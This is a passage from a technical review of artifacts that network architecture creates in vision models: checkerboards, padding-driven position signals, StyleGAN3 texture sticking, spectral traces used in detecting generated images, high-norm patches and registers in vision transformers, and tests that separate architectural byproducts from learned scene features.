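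Programmers can reduce the problem by giving the kernels for the interleaved maps identical starting weights. The layer then begins training as a convolution followed by nearest-neighbour resizing, with no grid in uniform areas. But the kernels can diverge during training. The image decoder in *VFM-VAE* (2025) still applies a fixed blur after each PixelShuffle to suppress checkerboards. Blurring is simple and reliable, but it weakens real fine detail, which later layers have to restore.

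### Units that cause artifacts

Some visible faults in generated images come from a small number of units. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) looked for such units in pretrained Progressive GANs that generate indoor and outdoor scenes. For each of the 512 units in the fourth layer, they displayed the ten images out of 1,000 for which the unit was most active. In about ten minutes, they picked out 20 units whose images had noticeable artifacts. They then set these units to zero without retraining the network.

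| Units silenced | FID | People who found the changed image more realistic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.16 | |
| 20 chosen for artifacts | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 chosen at random | 43.17 | 49.9% |

The FID scores are for 10,000 images that strongly activated the chosen units, so they measure how well the method repairs faulty images rather than how much it improves the average image. This selection also weakens the random control, because the random units were probably not unusually active in those images and silencing them would change little. A fairer control would collect images that strongly activate 20 random units and then silence those units.

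Bau and colleagues also tried to find the faulty units automatically. For each unit, they took the 10,000 images out of 200,000 that activated it most and computed their FID. The 20 units with the worst scores included 10 of the 20 that they had picked by eye.

GAN Dissection doesn't describe the artifacts as grids, and they are unlikely to be checkerboards. Progressive GAN uses resizing followed by convolution, not transposed convolution. Also, each position in the fourth of its 14 layers corresponds to a large block of pixels, so a unit there can't control individual pixels. The experiment gives good evidence that certain units contribute to the artifacts, but it doesn't link those units to a design choice because the architecture stayed the same.

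Another unit, from a generator of living rooms, was active wherever white bars ran along the top and bottom of the picture. It more likely reflects training photographs with such bars than detects the border, although Bau and colleagues didn't test this. Someone looking only at its activations could mistake it for a border detector.

### Padding as a source of layout

Stable Diffusion and some older generators rely on zero padding for the layout of their pictures. Xu and colleagues studied this in SinGAN, which learns from a single picture and produces variations of it from random noise. SinGAN keeps the layout of the original, even though the noise has the same statistics everywhere. Given such noise, a perfectly equivariant network would be as likely to put sky at the bottom as at the top.

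Zero padding marks the border even when the input is noise, because it changes the average activation there. If a feature map's values average 0.4 over many samples, the kernel (1, 1, 1) gives an average of 1.2 in the interior but 0.8 at either end. When Xu and colleagues removed the padding, SinGAN still generated the texture of balloons but lost the arrangement of the scene.

StyleGAN2 could also get positional information from the learned 4 × 4 grid of starting values it uses to build every image. Xu and colleagues replaced this grid with one that had the same value at every position. The standard generator still drew similar structures along the borders, while a version without padding filled the image with one colour or a repeating pattern. Padding alone was therefore enough to produce some layout.

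They also trained three generators without padding, then again with an explicit position code made of sine and cosine waves. The table uses FID for StyleGAN2 and the sliced Wasserstein distance for the other two. The sliced Wasserstein distance compares small patches of generated and real images at several scales. Lower is better for both.

| Generator | With padding | Without padding | Without padding, with position code |
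|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 5.68 | 6.13 | 5.86 |
| Progressive GAN | 4.15 | 8.53 | 5.69 |
| DCGAN | 19.07 | 31.24 | 17.93 |

The last column makes this better evidence than most comparisons of padded and unpadded networks. Removing padding can do harm in several ways, but the position code restores only position, and adding it recovered more than half of the loss in all three generators. Xu and colleagues also enlarged the maps slightly more at each upsampling step to prevent the shrinking that distorted some earlier tests on classifiers.

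When SinGAN generated a school of fish, the fish near the edges had more structure than those in the middle, much as Stable Diffusion's oversized images were most disordered in the centre. Another drawback, according to *InfinityGAN* (2021), is that a generator trained at one image size memorises the padding pattern for that size and works poorly at others. InfinityGAN's generator has no padding in the part that draws textures, and it can separately produce patches that join into one seamless image.

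### Details that stick to the pixel grid

In StyleGAN2, hair and fur tend to stay at the same pixels when the head moves. *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Aittala et al., 2021) calls this "texture sticking" and attributes it to position information from the image borders, from random noise that the generator adds at each pixel, and from aliasing. Aliasing occurs when a grid is too coarse to represent fine variation, which then shows up as a false pattern.

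Imperfect upsampling reveals position even far from a border. As the row 4 4 5 5 6 6 7 7 showed, one doubling can reveal whether a position is even or odd. Each further doubling adds another binary digit of the position. Three doublings turn a single value into eight positions, numbered 0 to 7. Position 5 is 101 in binary, which places it in the right half, in the left pair of that half, and on the right within that pair. A network that combines these digits can reconstruct exact coordinates.

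Karras and colleagues developed StyleGAN3 by redesigning the generator step by step to remove such clues. They surrounded each map with a 10-pixel margin, so that the border stayed outside the visible image, and used wider filters for upsampling. Activation functions such as ReLU also cause aliasing, because they create sharp corners that the grid can't represent. The new generator therefore doubles the map's resolution, applies the function, filters out the finest variation and shrinks the map again.

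The equivariance score measures how closely the image generated from a shifted input matches a shifted copy of the original image. It is in decibels, and higher is better. A score of 16 corresponds to a typical error of about 15% of the brightness range, and a score of 63 to about 0.07%.

| Cumulative change | FID | Equivariance to shifts |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 with an input that can shift | 4.79 | 16.2 |
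| Remove the noise at each pixel | 4.54 | 15.8 |
| Simplify the generator | 5.21 | 19.5 |
| Add margins and better upsampling filters | 6.02 | 24.6 |
| Filter the activation functions | 6.35 | 30.6 |
| Suppress fine variation more strongly in early layers | 4.78 | 43.9 |
| Let the generator shift and rotate its input | 4.64 | 45.2 |
| Choose filters separately for each layer | 4.62 | 63.0 |

Most of the improvement came after the step that dealt with borders, which suggests that aliasing was the larger problem. But the steps depend on one another, so the table can't show exactly how much each source contributed. For example, removing the noise made almost no difference at the start, but restoring it to the finished generator lowered the score from 63.0 to 24.5. For images 1,024 pixels wide, the new design took 42% longer to train than StyleGAN2 and achieved a similar FID.

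StyleGAN3's success without border cues is consistent with the finding that generators need position, because its input provides position explicitly. That input is made of waves, which the network can shift and rotate to place the whole image. Inside the trained network, some feature maps form coordinate systems that move with the surfaces of objects. A unit that encodes position can therefore be useful even after engineers have removed accidental sources of position information.

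Some details still stick to the pixel grid. In generated faces, the teeth don't move correctly when the head turns, perhaps because the discriminator scores images higher when the front teeth are at certain pixels. *Efficient Image Generation with Variadic Attention Heads* (2022) inspected StyleGAN3 samples by eye and also found bands in the skin texture of nearly all of them, and almost hexagonal patterns in a pair of glasses. It didn't find the same bands in StyleGAN2's images, so the new design may have replaced one kind of artifact with another.

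### Traces in the frequency spectrum

A grid too faint to see can still appear in an image's frequency spectrum, which measures how much of the image consists of coarse or fine patterns. A pattern that repeats every eight pixels produces sharp peaks at regularly spaced frequencies. Researchers have used such peaks to detect generated images.

Transposed convolution tends to produce these peaks. With a stride of 2, it is equivalent to inserting a zero between neighbouring values and then applying an ordinary convolution. Four ones become 1 0 1 0 1 0 1, and this alternation, the finest possible, remains in the output unless the kernel smooths it out. According to *Frequency-Domain AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), researchers traced spectral artifacts to these layers around 2020, but later work removed them by slightly changing a GAN's upsampling layer.

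Images can still contain traces of upsampling when a network avoids transposed convolution. *Decoupling Semantics and Fingerprints* (2026) finds regular stripes in the spectra of images from Progressive GAN, which resizes its feature maps instead, and attributes the stripes to upsampling.

Most current image generators produce a compressed grid of values, which a separate network, the decoder, enlarges into pixels. In *Beyond Spectral Peaks*, Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues (2025) found spectral peaks in images from several such systems, corresponding to patterns that repeat every 4, 8 or 16 pixels. They built a simple detector that filters out coarse content and averages the strength of the spectrum at the frequencies where peaks should lie. They set its threshold so that it falsely flagged 5% of a separate set of real images. The table shows the share of uncompressed generated images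 it caught.

| Generator | Peaks for a period of 8 | Peaks for a period of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Flux 1.1 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Leonardo AI | 100% | 100% |
| Midjourney | 100% | 99.7% |
| DALL·E 3 | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| Flux.1 | 64.4% | 51.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 59.4% | 97.4% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.6% | 33.4% |
| Starry AI | 30.4% | 23.3% |

We would expect a period of eight from a decoder that doubles the size three times. Mandelli and colleagues passed real photographs through the encoder and decoder of Stable Diffusion 3.5 without generating anything new, and peaks appeared in the spectra. The content still came from a camera, so the processing must have added the peaks. They were weaker than in fully generated images, so other parts of the generator may contribute too.

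Deep-learning detectors don't necessarily use these peaks. Mandelli and colleagues erased the peaks and retested five detectors that had worked well on the original images. The share of generated images they detected fell by about half for one detector, by 11% to 26% for another, and by less than 10% for the other three. These detectors may have learned to ignore peaks because their training included compressed images. JPEG compression works in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and adds its own grid, which can hide the generator's grid.

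Other parts of a network besides upsampling also leave spectral traces. In *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the spectra of real photographs keep falling as patterns get finer, while those of generated images rise again at the finest patterns. They attribute the rise to activation functions, which create finer patterns from coarser ones. For example, squaring a wave produces a wave with twice the frequency.

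To test this, Li and colleagues removed the activation functions from a Stable Diffusion decoder and passed photographs and noise through it. The rise almost disappeared. It was also much weaker with random weights, so this trace depends on both architecture and training, unlike the checkerboards that appear in untrained generators. But removing the activation functions from a trained decoder disrupts everything it does, which weakens the test. The accompanying theory also leaves out upsampling, so it can't rule out that upsampling contributes.

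The evidence about generators from 2025 and 2026 is less direct. The systems Mandelli and colleagues tested date largely from 2023 and 2024. *AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on images from 26 newer generators. NPR, a detector that looks for the relationships upsampling creates between neighbouring pixels, was 51.8% accurate as released, where guessing would score 50%. It caught only 5.4% of the generated images. Retraining on the new images raised its accuracy to 70.5%, and the best detector in the comparison reached 88.5%.

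These scores show that newer images still differ measurably from photographs, but not that upsampling causes the difference. Ding and colleagues saved all the images as JPEGs, which may have hidden some upsampling traces. Newer generators may also leave different traces. *EviDet* (2026) notes that NPR checks for a fixed 2 × 2 pattern and becomes less reliable when a generator uses a different upsampling method or refines the image more after upsampling.

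*Déjà VAE* (2026) found that decoders leave very specific traces. Its method compares an image with a copy passed through a decoder, and it worked much better with the generator's exact decoder than with a nearly identical one. The signal was weaker after JPEG compression, and the method could not recover it from a collection of web images with any of the decoders tried. Traces of upsampling probably persist in the raw output of many current generators, since their decoders still enlarge a small grid in steps. Confirming this would require repeating the test for spectral peaks on uncompressed images from the newest systems.

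## Do vision transformers have comparable artifacts?

Most of the artifacts described so far come from sliding a kernel over a grid. A vision transformer does this only once, at its input. A typical model cuts a 224-pixel image into 14 × 14 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. The patches tile the image exactly, so this step needs no padding. The model also adds a class token, which collects information about the whole image. In each layer, attention adds a weighted average of information from all the tokens to every token, and a small network processes each token separately, using the same weights for every patch. Neither step depends on where a patch lies, so designers supply positions explicitly. The older method adds a position code, a learned list of numbers for each place on the grid, to the tokens before the first layer.

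Vision transformers develop two kinds of artifact. A few patches have extremely large activations, and the feature maps contain a fixed pattern that depends on position.

### Patches with very large activations

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues found the first kind of artifact in DINOv2, a family of models that Meta trained on unlabelled images. They measured each token's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared values. In the largest model, most patch tokens had a norm below 100, but 2.37% had one above 150, and these outliers' norms were typically about ten times the normal size. The outliers received strong attention even though their patches were mostly plain background and closely resembled neighbouring patches.

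To find out what the outliers contained, Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on single tokens.

| What the classifier had to name | Accuracy from an ordinary patch | Accuracy from a high-norm patch |
|---|---|---|
| The patch's position in the grid | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| The object in an ImageNet photograph | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| The type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| The type of car | 10.8% | 85.2% |

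The high-norm patches held less information about their own position but more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model reuses patches with little useful content to store information about the whole image. They tested this by training models with registers, extra tokens that belong to no patch and whose final values the model discards. The large norms disappeared from the patches and appeared in the registers instead.

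Adding four registers increased computation by less than 2% and raised DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy from 84.3% to 84.8%. The benefit was much larger for LOST, a method that finds objects by comparing patches. Its success rate on one dataset rose from 35.3% to 55.4% with DINOv2 and from 11.7% to 27.1% with DeiT-III, a classifier trained on labels. The rate fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%, with OpenCLIP, which is trained to match images with captions.

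The architecture can make such patches useful. Attention weights must add up to 1, so an attention head (one of several attention calculations that run in parallel) must distribute its weight even when no token has useful information. It can put most of that weight on a token that contributes almost nothing. OpenCLIP's outliers seem to work this way, since Darcet and colleagues found that they were not visible in the values, the part of a token that attention passes on.

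There is evidence that registers serve two different functions, receiving attention that isn't needed elsewhere and storing information. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) built a single token from the largest activations of DINOv2's four registers. The token's effect on the other tokens had a similarity of 0.83 to the effect of the original four registers, where 1 means the same direction. Much of what registers do may therefore depend only on a few large activations. But *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of the concepts that DINOv2 represents, found some that were specific to registers and reflected lighting or motion blur, which is consistent with registers storing information.

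The architecture makes the outlier patches useful, but whether they appear depends on training and model size. In DINOv2, they emerged only after a third of training, whereas the padding patterns in convolutional networks grew sharply within the first ten epochs. Only the three largest of six model sizes had them. The original DINO had none, but OpenCLIP and DeiT-III models of the same size did.

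The outliers were more common near the image border, where at some positions more than 20% of patches had a high norm. Darcet and colleagues attribute this to how photographs are composed, usually with the subject in the centre and plain background around it, though it also looks like a padding effect. They didn't test this explanation by moving the subjects.

The map of outlier positions also contained vertical stripes, which did come from a design choice. During training, the original DINOv2 code shrank its 16 × 16 grid of position codes to 7 × 7 without smoothing it first. Some codes then had more influence on the result than others and received larger updates, much as uneven overlap in a discriminator gives more weight to some pixels of a generated image. When Darcet and colleagues trained models with smoothing, the stripes disappeared.

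### The units that create the outliers

Jiang and colleagues traced the outliers to a few units in the small networks that process each token. In an OpenCLIP model, the large norms first appeared after the sixth layer's small network, where fewer than ten units had consistently high activations at the outliers. The researchers ranked the units in the layers up to that point by average activation at outlier patches and called the top ten "register neurons".

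To test whether register neurons caused the outliers, they copied each neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set its other activations to zero. The outlier moved to the chosen patch. Doing the same with randomly chosen neurons had little effect, even when those neurons were given the register neurons' large activations. This last control is stronger than the one for padding-aware neurons because it shows that an equally large disturbance in other neurons doesn't produce the same effect.

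The method also works as a repair. Jiang and colleagues added one blank token to a trained model and moved the large activations there.

| DINOv2 version | LOST success rate | ImageNet accuracy with a linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2% | 86.3% |
| Blank token added after training | 53.8% | 86.3% |
| Trained with registers | 56.2% | 86.7% |

Setting the register neurons to zero in OpenCLIP reduced its ImageNet performance by about 20%. The model therefore needs the large activations, but they don't have to be in the image tokens. A survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), likewise describes registers as moving the effect rather than eliminating it.

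CLIP models can mislabel an object when someone writes a misleading word on it. In another experiment, the writing made the model mislabel 50.5% of such images. Moving the outliers onto the patches with writing reduced this to 7.5%, about the same as painting over the words. The outliers' large activations had evidently displaced the patches' own content.

Where register neurons fire depends on the image, but Jiang and colleagues describe the neurons' role as independent of it and say that comparing their activations with image features can't reveal that role. Someone looking at the patches where these neurons fire most strongly would probably see sky and blank walls and call the neurons background detectors. That label would predict where they fire but wouldn't describe their effect on the rest of the network.

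Both register neurons and padding-aware neurons can be misread in this way, but they have little else in common. Padding-aware neurons respond to a particular border, while register neurons respond to plain areas anywhere in the image. Researchers can also move the effect of register neurons to any patch.

Identifying outliers in other models is harder because no single cut-off suits them all. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the patches with the top 2% of norms in each model as outliers. Every model has a top 2%, so this rule can't show by itself that a model has the artifact. The paper also compares how similar these patches and the remaining patches are to their neighbours, which is more informative.

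### A pattern that stays in the same place

The second kind of artifact is a grid-like pattern in the feature maps. Yang, Luo and colleagues used three observations to trace it to position codes in *Denoising Vision Transformers* (2024). When they gave DINOv2 an input of zeros, the output still contained a pattern much like the one in maps of real photographs. A version of DINOv2 trained without position codes had no such pattern. In a video, the pattern stayed largely in place while the scene changed.

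The zero input resembles the blank-image test that exposed lines in the traffic-light detector. The patches differ only in their position codes, so any variation must come from those. But high-norm outliers also tend to appear in uniform areas such as a blank image, so the map could mix both artifacts. They are distinct, since Yang and colleagues found the fixed pattern in small models without extreme norms and, more weakly, in a DINOv2 trained with registers.

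They describe a transformer's output for an image x as

output ≈ f(x) + g(position) + h(x, position)

where f depends only on content, g is the fixed pattern and h is whatever depends on both. To separate these parts, they compared many crops of the same photograph. An object's content should stay the same from crop to crop, while the fixed pattern should stay at the same grid positions. They then measured how strongly each part depended on position, with 0 meaning no dependence.

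| Features | CLIP | DeiT-III | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Content f | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Fixed pattern g | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.54 |

The content part of DINOv2 still depends somewhat on position. Some of this dependence may be legitimate, because skies and roads usually appear in particular places in photographs.

Removing the pattern improved the features in a test that labelled pixels by comparing them with labelled examples. Combining features from many crops raised DINOv2's score from 65.4% to 67.8%, and also modelling the fixed pattern raised it to 70.8%. Just over half of the total gain came from separating out the pattern.

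Like the effects of zero padding, the position pattern appears on a blank image and stays in place when the content changes. Padding provides a position signal only at the border, and later layers have to carry it inward, whereas position codes reach every patch before the first layer. Designers add position codes deliberately, but they don't intend position to remain in the output, where users expect a description of content.

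The two transformer artifacts can also combine. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a robot controller built on SigLIP, an image encoder trained with captions. A few of SigLIP's position codes had extreme norms, including one of 313 when the average was 22. Patches at those positions attracted attention regardless of what the camera showed. The designers added registers, but early in further training the registers had barely changed and the outlying codes remained.

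### How training affects position features

Mannes and colleagues found features for bands of rows and columns using sparse autoencoders, one of which was trained on the original DINO. DINO's 18 position features resembled those in three classifiers with the same architecture, but the four models differed in how deep into the network they kept position information. Mannes and colleagues shuffled the image content and trained linear probes to predict each patch's exact position among the 196 on the grid. The probes were nearly perfect for all four models before the first layer's attention or soon after it. At the start of the last layer, they were right for 68.8% of patches in DINO but only 8.1% in a standard classifier.

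The same architecture can therefore preserve position or discard most of it. Pawlowsky and colleagues found a similar contrast in more models, using 100 microscope images of materials with no natural top or bottom. They trained a linear read-out to predict coordinates on a small sample of patches and tested it on the rest. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

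| Model | How it learned | Position codes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Images without labels | Rotary | 0.97 |
| DINOv2 (small) | Images without labels | Added once | 0.86 |
| Masked autoencoder | Filling in hidden patches | Added once | 0.79 |
| Segment Anything | Filling in patches, then outlining objects | Added once | 0.77 |
| CLIP | Matching images with captions | Added once | 0.12 |
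| EVA-02 | Imitating CLIP's features | Rotary | 0.09 |
| Standard classifier | Labels | Added once | 0.07 |

Some channels in DINOv2 were almost pure ramps that rose across the image regardless of what it showed. Pawlowsky and colleagues conclude that training without labels preserves position more strongly. The absence of labels is not the whole explanation, because Mannes and colleagues found an exception, a classifier trained on labels with a different optimisation method, from which position was still 91.3% readable at the start of the last layer. Whether a task needs detail about individual patches may matter too, which would fit the high score of Segment Anything.

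Rotary codes appear at both ends of the table, so the type of code doesn't determine the result either. Mannes and colleagues found that models with rotary codes, which convey only relative positions, take absolute position from the image border. This is the closest parallel to padding effects, because the edge of the grid unintentionally provides a position signal. In DINOv3, individual channels were more strongly linked to position in deeper layers, as we would expect if each layer adds to the signal. *AutoRASOR* (2026), which describes an automated microscope operator, reports the same trend.

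### Reducing the position pattern in newer models

DINOv3 includes registers. To limit the model's dependence on position, its designers also randomly scaled the patch coordinates by a factor between 0.5 and 2 during training (*Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"*, 2025). This changes the distances between patches but leaves the same patches at the border, which may be why it didn't remove the position signal.

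Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues (2026) found in *INSID3* that the signal causes false matches between images. When they searched for patches similar to an object on the left of one photograph, DINOv3 also highlighted unrelated areas on the left of another. They suspect that Gram anchoring is the cause. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, 2025) introduced this training method to stop patch features from deteriorating during long training. The method stabilises the similarities between patches, and might also strengthen similarities due to position. Testing this would require training a comparable model without Gram anchoring.

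Cuttano and colleagues' correction needs no training. They pass an image of random noise through the model, find the main directions in which its features vary, and remove those directions from the features of real images. If position lay entirely along the first of two axes, the feature (3, 4) would become (0, 4). The correction improved the matching of corresponding points on objects by up to 6.6 percentage points. It also removes any other content along those directions. They keep the original features for grouping patches within one image, where position helps.

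*Lens* (2026) uses the same correction to search satellite images, and estimates the directions from a constant image. *Franca* (2025) instead trains an extra component to remove position from a model's features, and finds that about 10,000 images are enough to train it.

Pawlowsky and colleagues replaced the position codes in DINOv2 and DINOv3 with ALiBi, which reduces attention more between patches that are farther apart. They measured distance as if opposite sides of the image were joined, so no patch was at a border, just as circular padding removes the border from a convolution. After they trained the modified models further to imitate the original models' features, the position scores fell from 0.86 to −0.06 for DINOv2 and from 0.97 to −0.31 for DINOv3. (A negative score means the read-out did worse than guessing the average.) When they instead gave DINOv2 fixed wave-shaped codes and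 trained it the same way, the position pattern returned, so the further training alone did not remove it.

The ALiBi version of DINOv2 labelled pixels in ordinary photographs about as well as the original. It did visibly better on microscope images of battery electrodes, where a classifier trained on the original features at a few labelled spots had learned to use position to predict the material. The ALiBi version was weaker on large objects. When Pawlowsky and colleagues enlarged a photograph of a dog, the original model still gave the parts of the head similar features, while the ALiBi version responded more to local colour and texture.

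## How can an architectural byproduct be told from a learned feature of scenes?

Every unit depends on the architecture to some extent. A network whose kernels were all one pixel wide would have no edge detectors, because it couldn't compare neighbouring pixels. It would still be odd to call edge detectors a byproduct of wide kernels, since they respond to something in the picture. A padding-aware neuron responds to the padding added around the picture. To classify a unit, researchers need to know both what makes it respond now and why training produced it. Most tests address only one of these questions, so a single test is rarely enough.

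### What each test can show

The simplest test is to look for the pattern in a network with random starting weights. If the pattern is there, no photograph or label can have caused it. Its absence is harder to interpret, because training can produce a pattern for reasons unrelated to scenes. The result can vary with the architecture. Lin and colleagues could read position from untrained VGG-19 networks with zero padding, but the score for ResNet-50 was .096, less than the standard deviation of .118 across five networks. Their signal-to-noise measure ranked the two architectures in the opposite order.

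Nobody seems to have counted padding-aware neurons in an untrained network, although the result could change what the published counts mean. Suppose random initialisation produces the kernel (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and the input is a row of ones. With zero padding, the output is 0.4 in the interior, −0.1 at the left end and 0.3 at the right end, so it differs at each border before any training. Many random units might pass the detection test this way, since the maps of an untrained network probably vary little. If so, training might have preserved some of the 81 padding-aware units in ResNet-50 rather than created them.

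A blank or random image contains no scene, but the network's weights still reflect the training photographs, so this test shows what a trained unit responds to, not why the unit formed. The test also needs a check with real photographs, because a network may behave unusually on a blank image. *Debugging the Internals of Convolutional Networks* describes both steps for DeepLab-V3, a network that labels pixels. When the input was an image of zeros, most feature maps in one layer were constant, but several contained lines, which also appeared with a natural image. For ResNet-18, Alsallakh and colleagues averaged the feature maps of 20 random images. Lines built up from layer to layer with zero padding, while circular and mirror padding largely prevented them.

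Retraining a network with only one design choice changed gives the best evidence that the choice matters. Often something else changes too, as when removing global average pooling also enlarged the next layer. Starting weights can also distort the comparison. Lin and colleagues trained networks to find the most eye-catching object in a picture, and the version with random padding scored .257, compared with about .625 for the other padded versions. They suspect that it failed because it started with weights learned with zero padding. A fair comparison would train every version from scratch, more than once.

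Researchers can also keep the architecture and alter the training images, as in the rotation experiment on banding. If the pattern changes, it depends on the images, but it may also depend on the architecture. A stronger version would remove the consistent vertical order of scenes, for instance by rotating each photograph by a random multiple of 90 degrees. If that order causes the bands, they should fade. For border units, researchers could train the network on photographs whose subjects lie at the edge as often as in the centre, to test whether the units depend on the way photographers frame animals.

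Changing a trained network while it runs shows what the network relies on now, but not how that reliance arose. The test also needs a control that disturbs other units equally. The experiments by Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues on border units and by Islam and colleagues on position-coding channels probably lacked one. Islam and colleagues also silenced channels in groups of 100 at successive points in their ranking, and silencing lower-ranked groups generally did less harm. We would expect this whether the ranking measures position coding or the size of activations.

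Moving the picture within the frame separates content from position more directly. A response to content moves with the content, while a response to the border stays where it is. Shifting by a multiple of the network's total stride, which is 32 pixels in many classifiers, avoids changing how objects line up with the strides. Any shift still changes what lies next to the padding, so researchers need to average over many photographs.

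The table applies the six tests to four cases. A dash marks a test that nobody seems to have run on that case.

| Test | Border units | Weight banding | Checkerboards in generators | Position-coding channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Units not counted, but position readable from VGG-19's maps | – | Present | – |
| Blank or random input | Border lines in feature maps | Not applicable to weights | Uniform input gives a grid | – |
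| Retraining, design changed | Units not counted, but position easiest to read with zero padding | Gone without pooling in three of four networks | Gone with resizing | Location readable with zero, reflect and replicate padding |
| Retraining, images altered | – | Bands turn with the photographs | – | Location harder to read after training on varied positions |
| Change at run time, random control | Class scores shift, few answers change | – | – | More harm than silencing random channels |
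| Shifting, cropping or mirroring | Detector's blind spot stays in place | – | – | Mirroring changes their means, but also reverses edges |

None of the four cases has a clear result for every applicable test. The cause of checkerboards is the clearest, because they appear in untrained generators and so don't require learning. Most results for border units describe whole feature maps or whole networks, and only the change at run time targeted the units themselves.

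### Three relations between architecture and learning

Checkerboards, border units and bands all count as architectural byproducts because they change when a design choice changes. But architecture and learning contribute to them in different ways.

Uneven overlap alone can produce a checkerboard, whatever the training images contain. The overlap is present before training, though training can weaken or strengthen the checkerboard. Likewise, the path counts of Alsallakh and colleagues depend only on kernel sizes, strides and padding.

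A border unit is a learned response to a signal that the architecture supplies. Zero padding makes the border detectable, and even random kernels can respond to it, but training determines how far the signal travels and how later layers use it. Both therefore depend on the task, as the read-out tests on VGG networks suggested.

*Weight Banding* proposes that the bands preserve spatial layout that pooling would discard. If so, the network may have learned them to compensate for its architecture. If they are instead a side effect of how pooling averages the training signal, they are more like checkerboards, although the training photographs would still determine their direction.

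Position-coding channels may combine a learned response with a workaround for the loss of position information in pooling, since padding can supply the position signal and the channels' averages can preserve it. Some may instead be ordinary scene features, such as roofline detectors, that the mirror test wrongly flags as position codes.

The right way to deal with an unwanted pattern depends on these differences. Replacing the upsampling layer removes the cause of a checkerboard without removing anything the network needs. Removing zero padding can take away information that the network uses, as happened in some image generators. Forcing the bands out of the last layer while keeping the pooling might destroy layout information, if the bands do preserve it.

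### Recurrence across networks

A feature that appears in many networks may reflect something general about images. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed that analogous features form across models and tasks, which it called universality. It reported that AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet all had curve detectors, as well as high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine patterns on one side and coarse patterns on the other. Some low-level features also appeared in models trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. The paper described this evidence as anecdotal and warned that two units can be highly correlated without detecting the same thing. For example, a detector of fur texture might be highly correlated with a detector of dogs' bodies.

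Border units fit the universality claim as worded, since Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found them in all three networks they examined. But all three networks use zero padding and were trained on ImageNet, which may be why the units recur. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues expect border units in most or all models with constant padding. They also think models adapted from such networks probably inherit them, though they didn't test this. If they are right, border units could be as common as curve detectors without reflecting anything in the photographed scenes.

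Finding the same kind of unit in several networks is more informative when the networks differ in the suspected cause. A direct test would be to run the same detection method on classifiers trained from scratch with reflect padding. If dozens of units still met the detection criterion, something other than zero padding would have to explain them. Recurring bands are similarly hard to interpret, because most of the networks that have them also use global average pooling.

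Vision transformers also encode position, and some get it from the edge of the patch grid even though they have no padding. Encoding position may therefore be partly a general tendency, since the information seems useful to very different architectures. Zero padding may explain only the form this takes in convolutional networks, where units respond to a frame of zeros.

Besides recurrence, Olah and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence that a unit detects curves, and they recommend them for other features too. Three of these (optimized images, top-activating photographs and synthetic pictures) vary the picture but not the padding, so they can miss a border unit. Rotating the picture is more revealing. As a curve turns, one curve detector stops responding and the next one starts, but a top-border unit would keep responding along the top.

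The remaining evidence comes from the connections between units. Researchers can trace how earlier units produce a unit's response, check which later units use it, and rebuild the detector with weights set by hand. These methods could expose a border unit because its kernel would show how it uses the padding. They also produce testable predictions, since someone who understands a unit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change.

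### Optimized images and top-activating examples

Common methods can fail badly on the toy border detector described earlier. Its output is 0.5 at the left border of every image and can't be higher anywhere else, so all photographs tie when we rank them by the unit's highest activation. If we rank them by its average activation instead, the top photographs are those with large areas where the incoming maps are zero.

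An optimized image has the same problem. Changing the pixels can't affect the unit's output at the left border, so optimization can raise its average output only by switching off the incoming maps elsewhere. Both methods would make the unit look like a detector of empty areas. Real border units also respond somewhat to the picture, so the methods would probably be less misleading for them.

*Feature Visualization* (2017) argues that optimization helps separate what causes a response from what merely accompanies it in photographs. This works only if the cause is in the image. The article also recommends randomly shifting, rotating and scaling the image before each optimization step. These transformations suppress fine noise, but they should also blur any pattern that must lie at a fixed distance from the border.

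Optimized images can be unreliable for other units too. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) added small circuits to InceptionV1 that distinguished optimized images from photographs. The circuits made the optimized images for every unit in the last layer misleading, while accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, a different method gave all 512 units in one layer nearly identical optimized images without changing the network's accuracy. Both results required deliberate tampering, so they don't show that optimized images are typically this misleading.

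The researchers also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. They compared its activations for an image optimized for a class with its activations for photographs of that class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the optimized images scored close to 0, so the network processed them very differently from photographs of the same class. They scored higher in later layers. The test covered only units that represent classes, so it gives no direct evidence about border units.

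Suppose we know exactly which images produce a unit's highest and lowest outputs, and what those outputs are. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, this doesn't guarantee a correct prediction of whether the unit's output for another image will be closer to the highest or the lowest. They recommend using optimized images to explore ideas about a unit but not to confirm them, and add that reliable conclusions require other knowledge about the network. For a border unit, that would include how the network pads its maps.

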